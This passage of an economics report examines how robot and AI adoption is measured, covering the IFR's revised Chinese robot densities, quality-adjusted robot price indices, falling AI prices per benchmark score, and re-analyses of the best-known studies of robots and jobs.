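China has more than two fifths of the world's robots, so the revision of its figures also lowered the averages. The world density for 2024 fell from 177 to 132. For Asia, the IFR published a density of 182 for 2023 and then 131 for 2024. It described the 2024 figure as an increase of 11 percent, which is correct against its revised figure for 2023, but anyone comparing the densities in the two press releases will calculate a fall of 28 percent. The United States rose from tenth place to eighth, and gained one of those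 two places because China dropped below it.

All of this came from the denominator. The IFR's count of Chinese robots, which Michael did not dispute, remained at about 2 million in use and 295,000 installed in 2024, more than half of the world's installations. Studies that divide the IFR's robot counts by their own employment data are therefore unaffected, but studies that used the published densities for China need redoing. Demaitre (2026), in *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*, quotes Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International, who welcomed the correction and expected it to affect geopolitical debates about robots.

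### Chinese output, sales and installations

The count of Chinese robots has a puzzle of its own, because official output is almost twice as high as the IFR's installations.

| Measure for 2024 | Units | Compiled by |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 556,000 | National Bureau of Statistics |
| Sales | about 302,000 | Chinese Institute of Electronics |
| Installations | 295,000 | IFR |

The output figure comes from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2025) and covers only firms above a certain size, so total output was probably higher still. The sales figure comes from Liu's *China's Industrial Robot Installations Rose 5% Last Year Amid Global Decline* (2025). *China's industrial robot sales shrink for first time in 5 years*, by Cao, reports a similar figure of 300,000 from the consultancy GGII. The sales and installation figures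 indicate a similar market size but opposite trends, as GGII estimated that sales fell by 5 percent, while the IFR reported that installations rose by 7 percent.

China's output exceeds its installations by 261,000 robots. Exports probably explain only a small part of this gap, though a robot made in China and shipped to Vietnam does count as Chinese output and as a Vietnamese installation. Song Xiaogang, the head of the Chinese robot association, told the IFR in August 2024 that exports made up less than 5 percent by the association's statistics. At that share, exports would account for less than about 28,000 of the 556,000 robots produced. Exports have grown quickly since, by 61.5 percent in the first half of 2025 according to Chinese customs figures in SMM's *General Administration of Customs*.

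Even so, by the IFR's own figures, exports cannot explain the whole gap. Factories outside China installed about 247,000 robots in 2024, so a gap would remain even if all of them had come from China. Imports add to the unexplained part, because an imported robot counts towards Chinese installations but not Chinese output. Foreign suppliers sold 43 percent of the robots installed in China in 2024, but some of these suppliers build robots in China, and the published figures do not give the number imported.

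The IFR and the bureau also seem to disagree about how many robots China makes. TechNode's *China installed nearly 300,000 industrial robots in 2024* (2025) relays a New York Times report, citing unpublished IFR data, that China made a third of the world's industrial robots in 2024. If world production was about equal to world installations of 542,000, China made roughly 180,000 robots, less than a third of the official output. The IFR's share may count only Chinese companies, whereas national output statistics normally include foreign-owned plants, which could explain part of the gap. Chinese suppliers installed about 168,000 robots at home, which would leave only about 12,000 for exports and for foreign-owned factories in China.

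Differing definitions could explain more of the gap. The CMR Industry Alliance, a Chinese trade group, reports sales of 139,000 mobile robots in 2024, most of which the IFR would class as service robots. The bureau also has a separate category for service robots, but it is unclear whether it puts mobile robots there. If it counted all 139,000 as industrial, the gap would shrink to 122,000, and subtracting exports of 28,000 would reduce it to about 94,000. The bureau may also include simpler machines with one or two axes, or equipment dedicated to a single machine, but there is no published number for either.

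Manufacturers missing from the data are another possible cause. The Chinese association can report only its members' sales, so the IFR misses any manufacturer that neither belongs to the association nor reports to the IFR directly. These manufacturers would need to supply almost a quarter of the Chinese market to explain the remaining 94,000. The sales estimates of about 300,000 suggest that the omission is not that large, but this evidence is not strong because the compilers may have relied on the same association's data.

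Unsold stock is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because manufacturers would have to be storing hundreds of thousands of robots a year. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese factories keep robot roll out despite global decline* puts official output at nearly 370,000 in the first half of 2025 alone, while the IFR counted 354,000 installations in China in the whole of that year.

Official output is therefore a poor guide to how many robots Chinese factories have adopted, and some of the gap remains unexplained. If the 94,000 were all ordinary industrial robots in Chinese factories that the IFR had missed, adding them would raise the 2024 density only from 166 to about 174. Missing that many robots in each of the last several years would matter much more, because every missed robot stays out of the estimated stock for twelve years.

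## Adjusting for price and quality, in robots and in AI

Even a complete count of the world's robots would treat a small arm that packs chocolates as equal to a machine that lifts car bodies. It would also miss improvements. If a factory replaces ten old robots with ten that work twice as fast, the count stays at ten. A researcher who compares robot numbers with employment would see no new automation there and have to attribute any job losses to something else.

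Failing to adjust for quality distorts comparisons between industries more when some robots improve faster than others. If welding robots improve faster than assembly robots, for example, a study will understate robot growth more for car makers, which rely on welding robots, than for electronics companies, which rely on assembly robots. If all robots improve at the same pace, the study understates growth in every industry by the same proportion.

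Spending reflects quality better than a count does, because better machines usually cost more. But spending also moves with prices, so researchers need a price index to convert it into a quantity:

**change in quantity = change in spending / change in price**

If spending rises by 20 percent and prices fall by 40 percent, the quantity doubles, because spending is 1.2 times its old level and prices are 0.6 times theirs (1.2 / 0.6 = 2). The result depends heavily on which price the researcher uses.

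### Average prices and system costs

The easiest price to calculate is the average, which is the total value of robots sold divided by the number sold. Jurkat and colleagues compiled these averages from the IFR's annual reports. In Germany the average fell from about $99,000 in 1990 to $50,000 in 2019, and in China from $51,000 in 2007 to $32,000 in 2019.

Part of this decline reflects a shift towards smaller robots. Suppose manufacturers sell 100 large robots at $80,000 and 100 small ones at $20,000, for an average of $50,000. The next year they sell 100 large and 300 small robots at the same prices. The average falls 30 percent, to $35,000, although no robot has become cheaper. The mix can also shift the other way. In Italy, the average price in dollars rose 45 percent between 1997 and 2005, while the IFR's index of list prices there fell 19 percent. Italian customers probably moved to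 larger or better-equipped robots, unless the national association changed what it included in sales.

Neither measure covers everything a factory has to buy. The IFR estimates that the robot makes up only about a third of the cost of an installed system, which also includes software, computers and other equipment. A manager deciding whether to automate a job will care about the price of the whole system. If a $50,000 robot in a $150,000 system halves in price and nothing else changes, the system becomes 17 percent cheaper.

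### The IFR's quality-adjusted index

The IFR published a better measure for the years 1990 to 2005. Five multinational manufacturers reported list prices and technical data for two clearly defined robot models every year. The IFR used these to calculate two price indices, one adjusted for quality and one unadjusted.

For the correction, the IFR divided a robot into three parts. It assigned a weight of 20 percent to the control unit, 40 percent to mechanical parts that change over time, such as arms and drives, and 40 percent to parts that stay the same, such as casings. It used American producer prices for computers to track the cost of the control unit. For the changing mechanical parts, it tracked speed and accuracy, weighted at 30 percent each, and maximum load and reach, weighted at 20 percent each. It assumed that costs rise in proportion to improvements in these characteristics.

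The IFR then estimated what a robot with the features of 2005 would have cost in each earlier year. The following simplified example uses invented numbers. A robot's list price falls from $100,000 in 1990 to $50,000 in 2005. Over those years, its speed improves by 80 percent, its accuracy by 60 percent, its maximum load by 30 percent and its reach by 10 percent, for a weighted average of 50 percent. Computers of equal power cost six times as much in 1990 as in 2005, or 500 percent more.

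| Part | Weight | Extra cost in 1990 | Mark-up on the 1990 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control unit | 20% | 500% | 100% |
| Changing mechanical parts | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Unchanging parts | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole robot | 100% | – | 120% |

The 2005 robot would therefore have cost $220,000 in 1990. Its actual price of $50,000 is 23 percent of that, so the adjusted index falls by 77 percent, compared with 50 percent for the unadjusted one. Most of the correction comes from computer prices, although the control unit has the smallest weight.

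Jurkat and colleagues point out that a normal price index holds quality constant and measures what it would cost to replace the old robot today. If the control unit accounts for 20 percent of the old robot's cost, cheaper computers can lower that replacement cost by at most 20 percent. Working backwards, by pricing a modern robot in 1990, removes this limit, because a modern controller would have been enormously expensive then. Few factories would have bought one at that price, so the adjusted index may exaggerate how much customers gained.

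| Price in 2005 (1990 = 100) | Unadjusted | Quality-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.1 | 17.0 |
| France | 43.6 | 18.1 |
| United Kingdom | 44.3 | 18.4 |
| Germany | 44.6 | 18.5 |
| Sweden | 56.2 | 23.3 |
| Italy | 58.4 | 25.2 |
| At fixed exchange rates | 53.5 | 22.1 |

Robot prices fell by roughly 40 to 60 percent, depending on the country, before correcting for quality. After the correction, a robot in 2005 cost less than a quarter of the 1990 price, or just over a quarter in Italy. Exchange rates explain much of the difference between countries, since about 90 percent of robot manufacturers came from Europe and Japan.

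The estimated quantity of robots depends heavily on which price is used. If American spending on robots had been the same in 1990 and 2005, the estimated quantity would have grown 1.9-fold with the average North American price, 2.4-fold with the unadjusted index and 5.9-fold with the adjusted one.

Dividing the unadjusted index by the adjusted one gives the IFR's implied estimate of quality. At fixed exchange rates, quality rose by about 8.7 percent a year between 1990 and 1999 but 3.3 percent a year between 2001 and 2005. The slowdown may not be real, because the IFR used one survey of manufacturers for the first period and another for the second, then joined the results.

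The IFR stopped producing the indices because they took a lot of effort and raised compliance issues. Price data from five competing companies are sensitive under the antitrust rules that also limit the IFR's industry figures. For later years, researchers who rely on the IFR have only average prices.

### Robot quality in Japan

Japan has two separate price series that extend further. Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Robot Quality*, used them to estimate quality between 1990 and 2018. The Japan Robot Association publishes sales and unit numbers by industry and application, which give prices without a quality correction. The Bank of Japan publishes a quality-adjusted price index for industrial robots. The estimate of quality is the first divided by the second:

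**quality per robot = unadjusted price / quality-adjusted price**

If robots sell for 10 percent less than before but the Bank of Japan finds that a robot of constant quality costs the same, customers must be buying robots that are 10 percent worse. Something like this seems to have happened after 2010, when the Bank's index stopped falling while prices in the association's data fell faster.

A few very expensive robots can distort the average, so Fujiwara and colleagues calculated the unadjusted price in twelve ways, some of which limit the influence of outliers or of changes in the mix. Quality rose in the 2000s under all twelve, typically by about 1 percent a year. In the 2010s it fell under ten of them. On average, annual growth was about 3 percentage points lower in the second decade. The slowdown averages 4.1 points in the six measures designed to limit outliers and 2.2 in the other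 six. (The paper gives 3.3 for the first group because four of its entries repeat the growth rate of the 2010s instead of subtracting that of the 2000s.)

Fujiwara and colleagues conclude that cheaper, lower-quality robots were spreading. But their method counts any error in the Bank of Japan's quality adjustment as a change in the robots' quality. If the Bank overlooks an improvement, its price index stays too high and the estimated quality comes out too low. In 2008, the Bank treated the new model as equal in quality to the old one for 38 percent of the quality-adjusted items in general-purpose machinery, the category that includes robots. The two series probably also cover different robots, and neither captures software that lets the same arm do more kinds of work.

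Lower quality per robot would not necessarily protect jobs either, because a simpler robot at half the price could make automation worthwhile for thousands of small factories that could never afford the better one.

### Cheaper robots and employment in Japan

Because robot counts are a rough measure, some economists study what happens when robot prices fall. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) applies this approach to Japan from 1978 to 2017, using data from the same robot association. It calculates an average robot price for each application, such as welding or assembly, and then a price for each industry based on the applications it used at the start of the period.

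In 1982 welding robots made up 46 percent of robot spending by makers of transport equipment but only 3 percent of spending by makers of electrical machinery, which mostly bought assembly robots. If the price of welding robots halves and other prices stay the same, the index falls by about 27 percent for the first industry and 2 percent for the second. The economists could compare employment in industries where robots became much cheaper with employment in those where they did not. This comparison is valid only if the initial mix of applications is otherwise unrelated to later job growth.

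They found that a 1 percent fall in robot prices increased the number of robots by 1.54 percent and employment by 0.44 percent. They repeated the analysis with prices paid by other industries and with export prices, because changes in demand from the industries under study might lower prices. The employment effect stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 percent. However, the sample is small, with 13 industries observed at eight points in time.

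The economists attribute the rise in employment to robots lowering production costs, which let companies sell more and hire more people. The fall in robot prices alone could hardly have had this effect. If robots account for 1 percent of an industry's costs, a 1 percent fall in their price lowers total costs by 0.01 percent, far too little to raise employment by 0.44 percent. Adachi and colleagues therefore treat falling prices as a sign of broader technical progress, which also enabled robots to take on new tasks. Their estimate cannot separate the effect of lower prices from the effect of these new tasks.

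It also has the problems of average prices. A shift to smaller welding robots would look like a price cut. Adachi and colleagues adjusted for quality by assuming that robots that sell better than their price predicts are better robots, and they got similar results. Fujiwara and colleagues object that such robots may be in greater demand for other reasons. The prices also leave out the rest of the system. If the rest did not become cheaper, system prices fell only about a third as fast as the data suggest, and the effect of a given fall in system prices would be up to three times as large.

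Adachi and colleagues also studied local labour markets, to allow a closer comparison with research on the United States. This analysis does use robot counts, with price changes as the instrumental variable. One more robot per 1,000 workers raised local employment by 1.94 percent, whereas the best-known American study found a fall of about 1.6 percent. The Japanese estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 3.8 percent.

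Other results are less favourable to labour demand than the headline figure. Average hours per worker fell by 1.93 percent, so total hours worked barely changed despite the rise in employment. Population grew in the same places, and the share of people with jobs did not change significantly. Hourly wages, however, rose by 4 percent.

The economists have changed their explanation of the contrast with America. In a 2021 summary for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, they pointed to exports of cars and electrical machinery, which gave companies a large market for their extra output. In the 2022 paper, they found no significant effect of robot prices on exports. Sales within Japan increased instead, and the economists argue that other countries could benefit in the same way. They also suggest that long-term contracts, seniority-based pay and company-level unions made Japanese workers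 less likely to resist robots, making it easier for firms to adopt them and expand. They do not test that idea against American data in the paper.

### Spending, tokens and the price of AI

For AI, the nearest equivalent to a robot count is a count of tokens, the fragments of words that AI companies use to measure and charge for text. Token counts have the same weakness as robot counts, since a token from a small model counts as much as one from the most capable model. They also depend on how a model works. If an older model answers a question in 200 tokens and a newer one writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning first, the count rises 25-fold, though the user still gets one answer.

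Spending on AI has to be divided by a price, as with robots, and AI prices are falling much faster than robot prices. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated how fast in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

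At that pace, the price of AI falls as much in seven months as the IFR's quality-adjusted price of robots did in fifteen years, so an analyst who ignores prices will quickly go wrong. Suppose a company spends $1,000 a month on AI and pays $1 for each task of a certain difficulty. A year later, the same task costs 7.7 cents, so the same monthly spending buys 13,000 tasks instead of 1,000.

The choice of index matters just as much, and estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It cites Erol and colleagues, who found a fall of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI ranged from 9- to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. These differences compound and become very large after two years of constant spending.

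| Estimate | Annual fall in price | Quantity after two years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Erol and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 3.2-fold | 10 |
| *The Price of Progress*, low end | 5-fold | 25 |
| *The Price of Progress*, high end | 10-fold | 100 |
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 169 |
| Erol and colleagues, MATH 500 | 24.5-fold | 600 |

Even on a single benchmark, prices don't fall at a constant rate. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The right price index for a company therefore depends on whether it buys the newest capabilities or waits for them to become cheap.

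### Why useful work grows more slowly

A 13-fold rise in the quantity of AI, measured this way, does not mean that AI does 13 times as much useful work. Many customers move to better, more expensive models instead of buying the same performance at a lower price. An earlier version of *The Price of Progress* found that the total cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or increased, even where the price of a given score had dropped.

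AI is also only part of the cost of most work, much as the robot is only part of the cost of an installed system. Suppose an AI draft of a document costs $1 and checking it takes $5 worth of a person's time. If the draft becomes 13 times cheaper, the cost of the finished document falls from $6 to about $5.08. A company with a budget of $6,000 can then produce about 1,180 documents instead of 1,000, an increase of 18 percent, while the benchmark-based index shows a 13-fold improvement. Output would rise much more if the AI became reliable enough to make checking unnecessary, but a lower price for the same benchmark score doesn't make the AI more reliable.

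Benchmarks also differ from jobs. Roodman and Bye call them an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the group's findings, includes a test from November 2026 in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The price of reaching a given benchmark score can therefore fall a lot without models becoming able to take over the work of Epoch's staff.

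The additional uses are probably less valuable as well. For the company that spends $1,000 a month, many of the extra 12,000 tasks were presumably not worth $1, or it would have paid for them before. Some may save no labour, such as a fifth version of an email that was already good enough.

For tasks that AI can already do reliably, further price cuts may hardly affect the decision to replace a worker. If answering a question takes $10 of an employee's time, using AI at 30 cents saves $9.70. At 0.04 cents, it saves almost $10, so a price drop of more than 700-fold increases the saving by only about 3 percent. Price matters more when one job requires thousands of model calls, as it can when AI agents work on a large program.

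### What payment records count and miss

Analysts often use payment records to track business spending. The best-known example is the Ramp AI Index, which puts the adoption rate among Ramp's customers at more than half. Payment records are more reliable than a manager's memory, and they are available quickly. But the adoption rate counts a company with one $20 subscription the same as one that spends millions.

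Payment records miss free chatbots, subscriptions that employees pay for themselves, and AI features included in the price of office software. They can also miss AI that a company buys through a cloud provider if the bill combines it with data storage. Employees' personal accounts matter most for estimates of how much work people do with AI, because employees use them at work but that use doesn't appear in the company's payment records.

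These gaps can make rising use look like a decline. Suppose a company with 100 employees pays for ten chatbot subscriptions, while another 30 employees use free versions. The payment records show one adopter and ten subscriptions, although 40 people use AI. The next year, the company's office software adds an AI assistant at no extra charge. The company cancels the subscriptions, and 70 employees start using the assistant. The payment records show that the company has stopped using AI, even though the number of users has risen by 75 percent.

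Falling prices make this problem worse, because a free product can match what customers had to pay for a year earlier. A plateau in the share of companies paying for AI could therefore mean either that adoption has stalled or that free and bundled tools have become good enough.

### Pricing AI in official statistics

To convert AI spending into quantities, a statistical office has to decide how much better each new model is. The Bank of Japan has nine methods of adjusting for quality changes in its price index for goods, according to Fujiwara and colleagues, but it uses just two of them for about two thirds of the items it adjusts. For 35 percent, it uses direct comparison, which treats the old and new products as equal in quality. For another 33 percent, it asks producers how much the improvement added to their costs.

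Direct comparison and the production-cost method would both work poorly for AI. Suppose a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month and the provider replaces the model with a much better one. Direct comparison would show no change in price or quality, so if spending stayed constant, the measured quantity would too. The production-cost method could do worse, because a new model can be both better and cheaper to run. The statistical office would then record the lower cost as a decline in quality.

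Another method uses the difference in price when the old and new products are on sale together. If the old model costs $10 per million tokens and the new one $12, the office treats the new model as 20 percent better. That is reasonable if customers choose freely between the two, but when a company launches a better model at the old price, the office records no improvement.

Hedonic regression, which the Bank uses for 8 percent of its adjusted items, estimates how much customers pay for particular characteristics. For AI these might include speed, the length of text a model can handle and benchmark scores. This method comes closest to Epoch AI's approach, but the office would still have to choose characteristics that matter for paid work, which benchmark scores capture only partly. For a $20 subscription whose model improves as quickly as Epoch AI's figures suggest, estimated annual growth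 in quantity could range from zero, under direct comparison, to 13-fold, under a benchmark-based index.

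## How data choices changed the estimated effect of robots on jobs

The two best-known studies of robots and employment both use the IFR's counts but reached different conclusions. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) found that robots raised productivity without significantly reducing total employment. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that each additional robot eliminated about 3.3 jobs in the United States. The results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Other economists have since shown that several of Graetz and Michaels' results also depend on which industries are in the sample.

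### Comparing industries and comparing places

Graetz and Michaels used data from 1993 to 2007 on 14 industries in 17 countries to test whether productivity, wages and employment grew faster in industries where robots per hour worked had risen more. They concluded that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, and that the share of work done by low-skilled employees fell.

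They calculated robot stocks from deliveries, writing off a fixed share each year, rather than using the IFR's own stock figures. They then ranked all the changes in robot use and replaced each industry's change with its percentile, which limits the influence of noise and extreme values.

Industries may buy robots because they are already growing or shrinking, so Graetz and Michaels also used two instrumental variables, both calculated from 1980 US data. One is the share of an industry's hours worked in occupations whose titles match jobs that robots can do, such as welding. The other is the share of its tasks that involve reaching and handling.

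Acemoglu and Restrepo compared places within one country. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are local labour markets, and followed them from 1990 to 2007. There are no robot counts for such small areas, so they estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries:

**exposure = sum over industries of (share of local jobs × increase in robots per 1,000 workers in that industry)**

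Suppose car makers add 8 robots per 1,000 workers and other industries add none. An area with 20 percent of its jobs in car making has an exposure of 1.6 (0.20 × 8), and an area with 2 percent has an exposure of 0.16. If the share of people with jobs falls by 0.72 percentage points more in the first area, the estimated effect is a fall of 0.5 percentage points per unit of exposure (0.72 / 1.44).

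The IFR has no industry breakdown for the United States before 2004, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot adoption by the same industries in Europe from 1993 as an instrument for American adoption. The data listed no industry for 30 percent of robots, and they allocated these across industries in the same proportions as the rest. They also used Denmark's 1996 industry breakdown to estimate its missing figures for 1993–95, and left out Japan because of its reclassification.

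The American figures for those years also include Canada and Mexico. Acemoglu and Restrepo consider this a minor problem, because the United States made up more than 90 percent of the North American market and their instrument removes the resulting noise. But an instrument removes only random noise, so if Canadian and Mexican robots inflate every American industry's figure by a ninth, the estimated effect per robot will still be a tenth too small.

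Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per 1,000 workers in an area reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, compared with an area that had no exposure to robots. That is about six jobs per robot, including jobs in local shops and services that lose customers. But the rest of the country gains from cheaper goods. They used a model of trade between areas to account for this, and estimated that the share of people with jobs fell nationally by 0.2 percentage points, or 3.3 jobs per robot. They measured only differences between areas, so the national figure depends on the model.

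Changing the robot data barely altered the local effect estimated in *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo), which went from 0.37 points in the 2017 working paper to 0.39 in the published article. The working paper measured European adoption by the 30th percentile of nine countries, while the published article used the average of five countries that were ahead of the United States in robotics.

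Other choices changed the estimate more. In the working paper, one more unit of exposure was associated with a fall in the share of people with jobs of 0.75 percentage points in census data, but 1.31 points in employers' records. The estimated national fall ranged from 0.18 to 0.34 points. It depended on how much of the job loss outside the most robotised industries Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed to weaker local spending, because they assumed that those losses would not add up to a national loss.

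### Industries with almost no robots

Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner, three economists based in Austria, re-ran Graetz and Michaels' analysis using code the pair had given them. In their February 2021 working paper, *Robots at Work?*, they pointed out that many of the industries in the sample had hardly any robots. The averages below come from the paper's December 2021 revision.

| Robots per million hours worked | 1993 | 2007 |
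|---|---|---|
| Transport equipment | 5.36 | 13.42 |
| Chemicals | 1.16 | 4.50 |
| Metal | 2.37 | 4.04 |
| Textiles | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Mining | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Paper | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Education and research | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Construction | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Ranking the changes hides how unevenly they are distributed. The median is 0.087 robots per million hours worked above the 5th percentile, while the 95th percentile is 7.823 above the median, a gap 90 times as large. The regression treats the two gaps as equal because each spans 45 percentiles. A million hours is about a year's work for 600 people, so the smaller gap amounts to one robot for every 6,900 workers and the larger to one for every 77.

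In the full sample, the coefficient for labour productivity is 0.663. Multiplied by 0.45, it predicts that productivity would grow by roughly an extra 35 percent over the 14 years across either gap. It is hard to see how one robot among 6,900 workers could raise productivity that much.

When Bekhtiar and colleagues kept only the nine manufacturing industries, the estimated effect of robots on productivity fell from 0.663 to 0.024. The original figure therefore came mainly from comparing manufacturing with the rest of the economy, and the two differ in many ways besides robots. The new estimate has a standard error of 0.191, so the data are compatible with effects from about −0.35 to 0.40, and robots may still have affected productivity.

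In a second test, Bekhtiar and colleagues gave each industry its own trend, so that the regression compared, for example, car makers in different countries. The coefficient was 0.274 with all industries and 0.237 with manufacturing alone. Neither is statistically significant, but they are close to each other, as we would expect if differences between industries had inflated the original estimate.

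The percentile ranking mattered less. Using the actual changes in robot use led to similar conclusions, although the estimates were less precise and the instruments became too weak by the usual standard.

### The instrument that changed sign

Restricting the sample also exposed a problem with the instrument based on reaching and handling. The estimated effect is the instrument's association with the outcome divided by its association with robot use, so the estimate changes sign if only the association with robot use does.

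Across all industries, more reaching and handling in 1980 predicted more robot adoption later (a coefficient of 2.141), but within manufacturing it predicted less (−4.466). Reaching and handling was the instrument for robot adoption, and its coefficient for productivity within manufacturing was 4.424. The estimated effect of robots there was therefore 4.424 / −4.466, or −0.99, which taken at face value means that robots made factories much less productive.

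The reversal arises because the industries form two clusters. Manufacturing industries mostly involve more reaching and handling than farms, schools and building firms, and they also have more robots, so a line through both clusters slopes upwards. A line through the manufacturing cluster alone slopes downwards. Bekhtiar and colleagues advise against using the reaching and handling instrument, because an instrument should push robot adoption in the same direction throughout the sample. The instrument based on replaceable hours passed this test because it was positively linked to robot use in both samples.

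### A more moderate revision

In the abstract of their February paper, Bekhtiar and colleagues wrote that the original effects "collapse" when the analysis covers only highly robotised industries. This overstated their own results, because the productivity effect returned once the regression controlled for workforce age. They made this more moderate finding central to their December 2021 revision. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner published a version in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* in 2024. Graetz and Michaels do not seem to have published a reply.

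The December version adds mining to the nine manufacturing industries. Its estimates with the replaceable-hours instrument and all control variables are as follows.

| Outcome | All 14 industries | Manufacturing and mining |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 1.207 | 0.614 |
| Prices | −0.879 | −0.496 (not significant) |
| Hours worked | −0.682 | 0.617 (not significant) |
| Wages | 0.049 (not significant) | −0.054 |

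The productivity effect is about half as large in the smaller sample but still positive. Converting such coefficients into an economy-wide total adds uncertainty. Using Graetz and Michaels' own conversion method, Bekhtiar and colleagues estimate that productivity in 2007 would have been 3.5 percent lower without robots, compared with 5.1 percent in the original study. The coefficient of 0.614 implies 4.4 percent, and the coefficient of 1.207 implies 13.5 percent, which they consider unreasonably high.

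The original study's positive effect on wages becomes negative, and the decline it found in the share of low-skilled work disappears. If anything, robots seem to have replaced middle-skilled workers, though that result is significant in only some versions of the regression.

The result for hours worked shows most clearly how the choice of sample can create an apparent effect. Hours fell by about 16 percent on average in manufacturing and mining and rose by about 2 percent in the other industries. In the full sample, anything more common in manufacturing and mining than elsewhere would therefore appear to reduce hours. Within manufacturing and mining, hours fell less in the industries that added more robots, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Bekhtiar and colleagues gave each industry its own trend, the estimate was close to zero in both samples.

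Leaving out the other industries also has a drawback. If robots caused part of the 16 percent decline across manufacturing as a whole, a comparison within manufacturing will miss it. The two groups also overlap in robot adoption, since paper makers added fewer robots per hour worked than mines did. Neither sample captures jobs that move to another industry or another country, so Bekhtiar and colleagues draw no conclusion about total employment.

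The choice of years also changed the estimated effect on productivity. In the February version, the estimates for 2008 to 2015 were close to zero and not significant. The December version starts in 2010 to avoid the financial crisis, and its estimates are about as large as those for 1993–2007, though imprecise. So it would be wrong to conclude from the February version that robots had stopped affecting productivity.

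The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) still relies on the original study. Its August 2026 position paper, *The Impact of Robots*, calls Graetz and Michaels "the key reference" on robots and productivity and credits robots with roughly a tenth of GDP growth in advanced economies. The passage does not mention the re-analysis. The re-analysis does not overturn the claim that robots raise productivity, but the size of the effect is much less certain than the position paper suggests.

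### The IFR's objection to the American estimate

In May 2020, after MIT's news office had publicised Acemoglu and Restrepo's findings, the IFR called the research "wrong" (Crowe 2020, *Robots vs. jobs*). It pointed to growth between 2013 and 2018, when the world's robot stock rose by about 65 percent and employment in the American car industry, the largest user of robots, rose by 22 percent, from 824,400 to 1,005,000.

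The IFR's argument does not refute the study, because Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how many more people would have had jobs with fewer robots. Employment can rise along with the number of robots without contradicting that estimate. For example, if recovering car sales after the 2008 recession had created 250,000 jobs and robots had removed 70,000, employment would still have grown by 180,000, almost exactly the increase the IFR cites. The IFR also set a worldwide robot count against employment in one American industry, and it had no comparison group.

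Acemoglu and Restrepo found similar effects when they excluded car makers. The areas most exposed to robots had not followed a different trend from other areas between 1970 and 1990, before robots became common.

The IFR's objection that the data end in 2007 was stronger, because an effect from the 1990s and early 2000s may not hold for later robots. The working paper reports similar results for periods ending in 2010 and 2014, which partly addresses this objection.

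News coverage probably made the estimate sound firmer than it is. *How many jobs do robots really replace*, an article republished by Robohub, reported that each robot "replaced about 3.3 workers nationally, on average", as if this were a direct count. The number comes from combining a local comparison with a model of trade.

### Averages across many studies

Acemoglu and Restrepo's working paper prompted many further studies, and several teams have since combined the results. *Is AI really coming for our jobs and wages?* (Coupe, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies with 2,586 estimates of how robots and automation affect wages. The average effect was close to zero and too small to matter economically. An earlier meta-analysis, also led from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, found a similar result for employment. Teams in Italy and Germany also found little consistent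 evidence of widespread job losses or wage cuts.

These averages are good evidence that robots do not reduce employment by a large amount everywhere, but weaker evidence that robots have no effect. If robots lower wages by 1 percent in half the places studied and raise them by 1 percent in the other half, the average effect is zero even though wages changed in every place. Random errors in robot data also push individual estimates towards zero, and averaging the estimates does not correct this.

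There is also less evidence than the number of estimates suggests. Many studies use the same IFR figures, so they share the same gaps and reallocated robots. One study can also contribute dozens of estimates by varying its control variables.

Averaging also mixes answers to different questions. Suppose a factory buys robots, wins orders from a competitor and hires 50 people, while the competitor dismisses 70. A study of firms will find that robot users added jobs, whereas a study of the whole industry will find a loss of 20. The IFR's position paper cites research on individual plants, including a finding that new hires rise by 24 percent in the year a plant adopts robots. Employment across the industry could still fall.

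### Separating data choices from real differences

The re-analysis of Graetz and Michaels shows most clearly how much the data matter, because it kept the same countries, years and robot counts and changed only the industries. This reduced the productivity coefficient from 0.663 to 0.024 and, with the replaceable-hours instrument, turned the estimate for hours worked from negative to positive. Choices like these could therefore explain much of the disagreement between studies, at least among those that compare industries across countries.

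Data choices probably do not explain all of the difference between the German and American estimates. Dauth and colleagues studied local labour markets in Germany with IFR data, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo did in the United States. According to Bekhtiar and colleagues' summary of the German results, manufacturing lost jobs to robots but services gained as many, so total employment did not change. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no such gains in other American industries. Since the two studies used similar robot data and methods, part of this difference is likely to be real, although the American industry figures begin eleven years later than the German ones and need more guesswork.

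The positive employment effect in Japan is harder to interpret. Unlike the American study, that study used another association's data, covered a different period and relied on changes in robot prices. The two published estimates therefore can't show how much of the gap between them comes from Japan itself.

Robot counts also ignore differences between robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that average robot prices range from about $44,000 to $88,000 across industries, which they describe as fairly similar. If price reflects what a robot can do, a count could understate automation in one industry by half relative to another.

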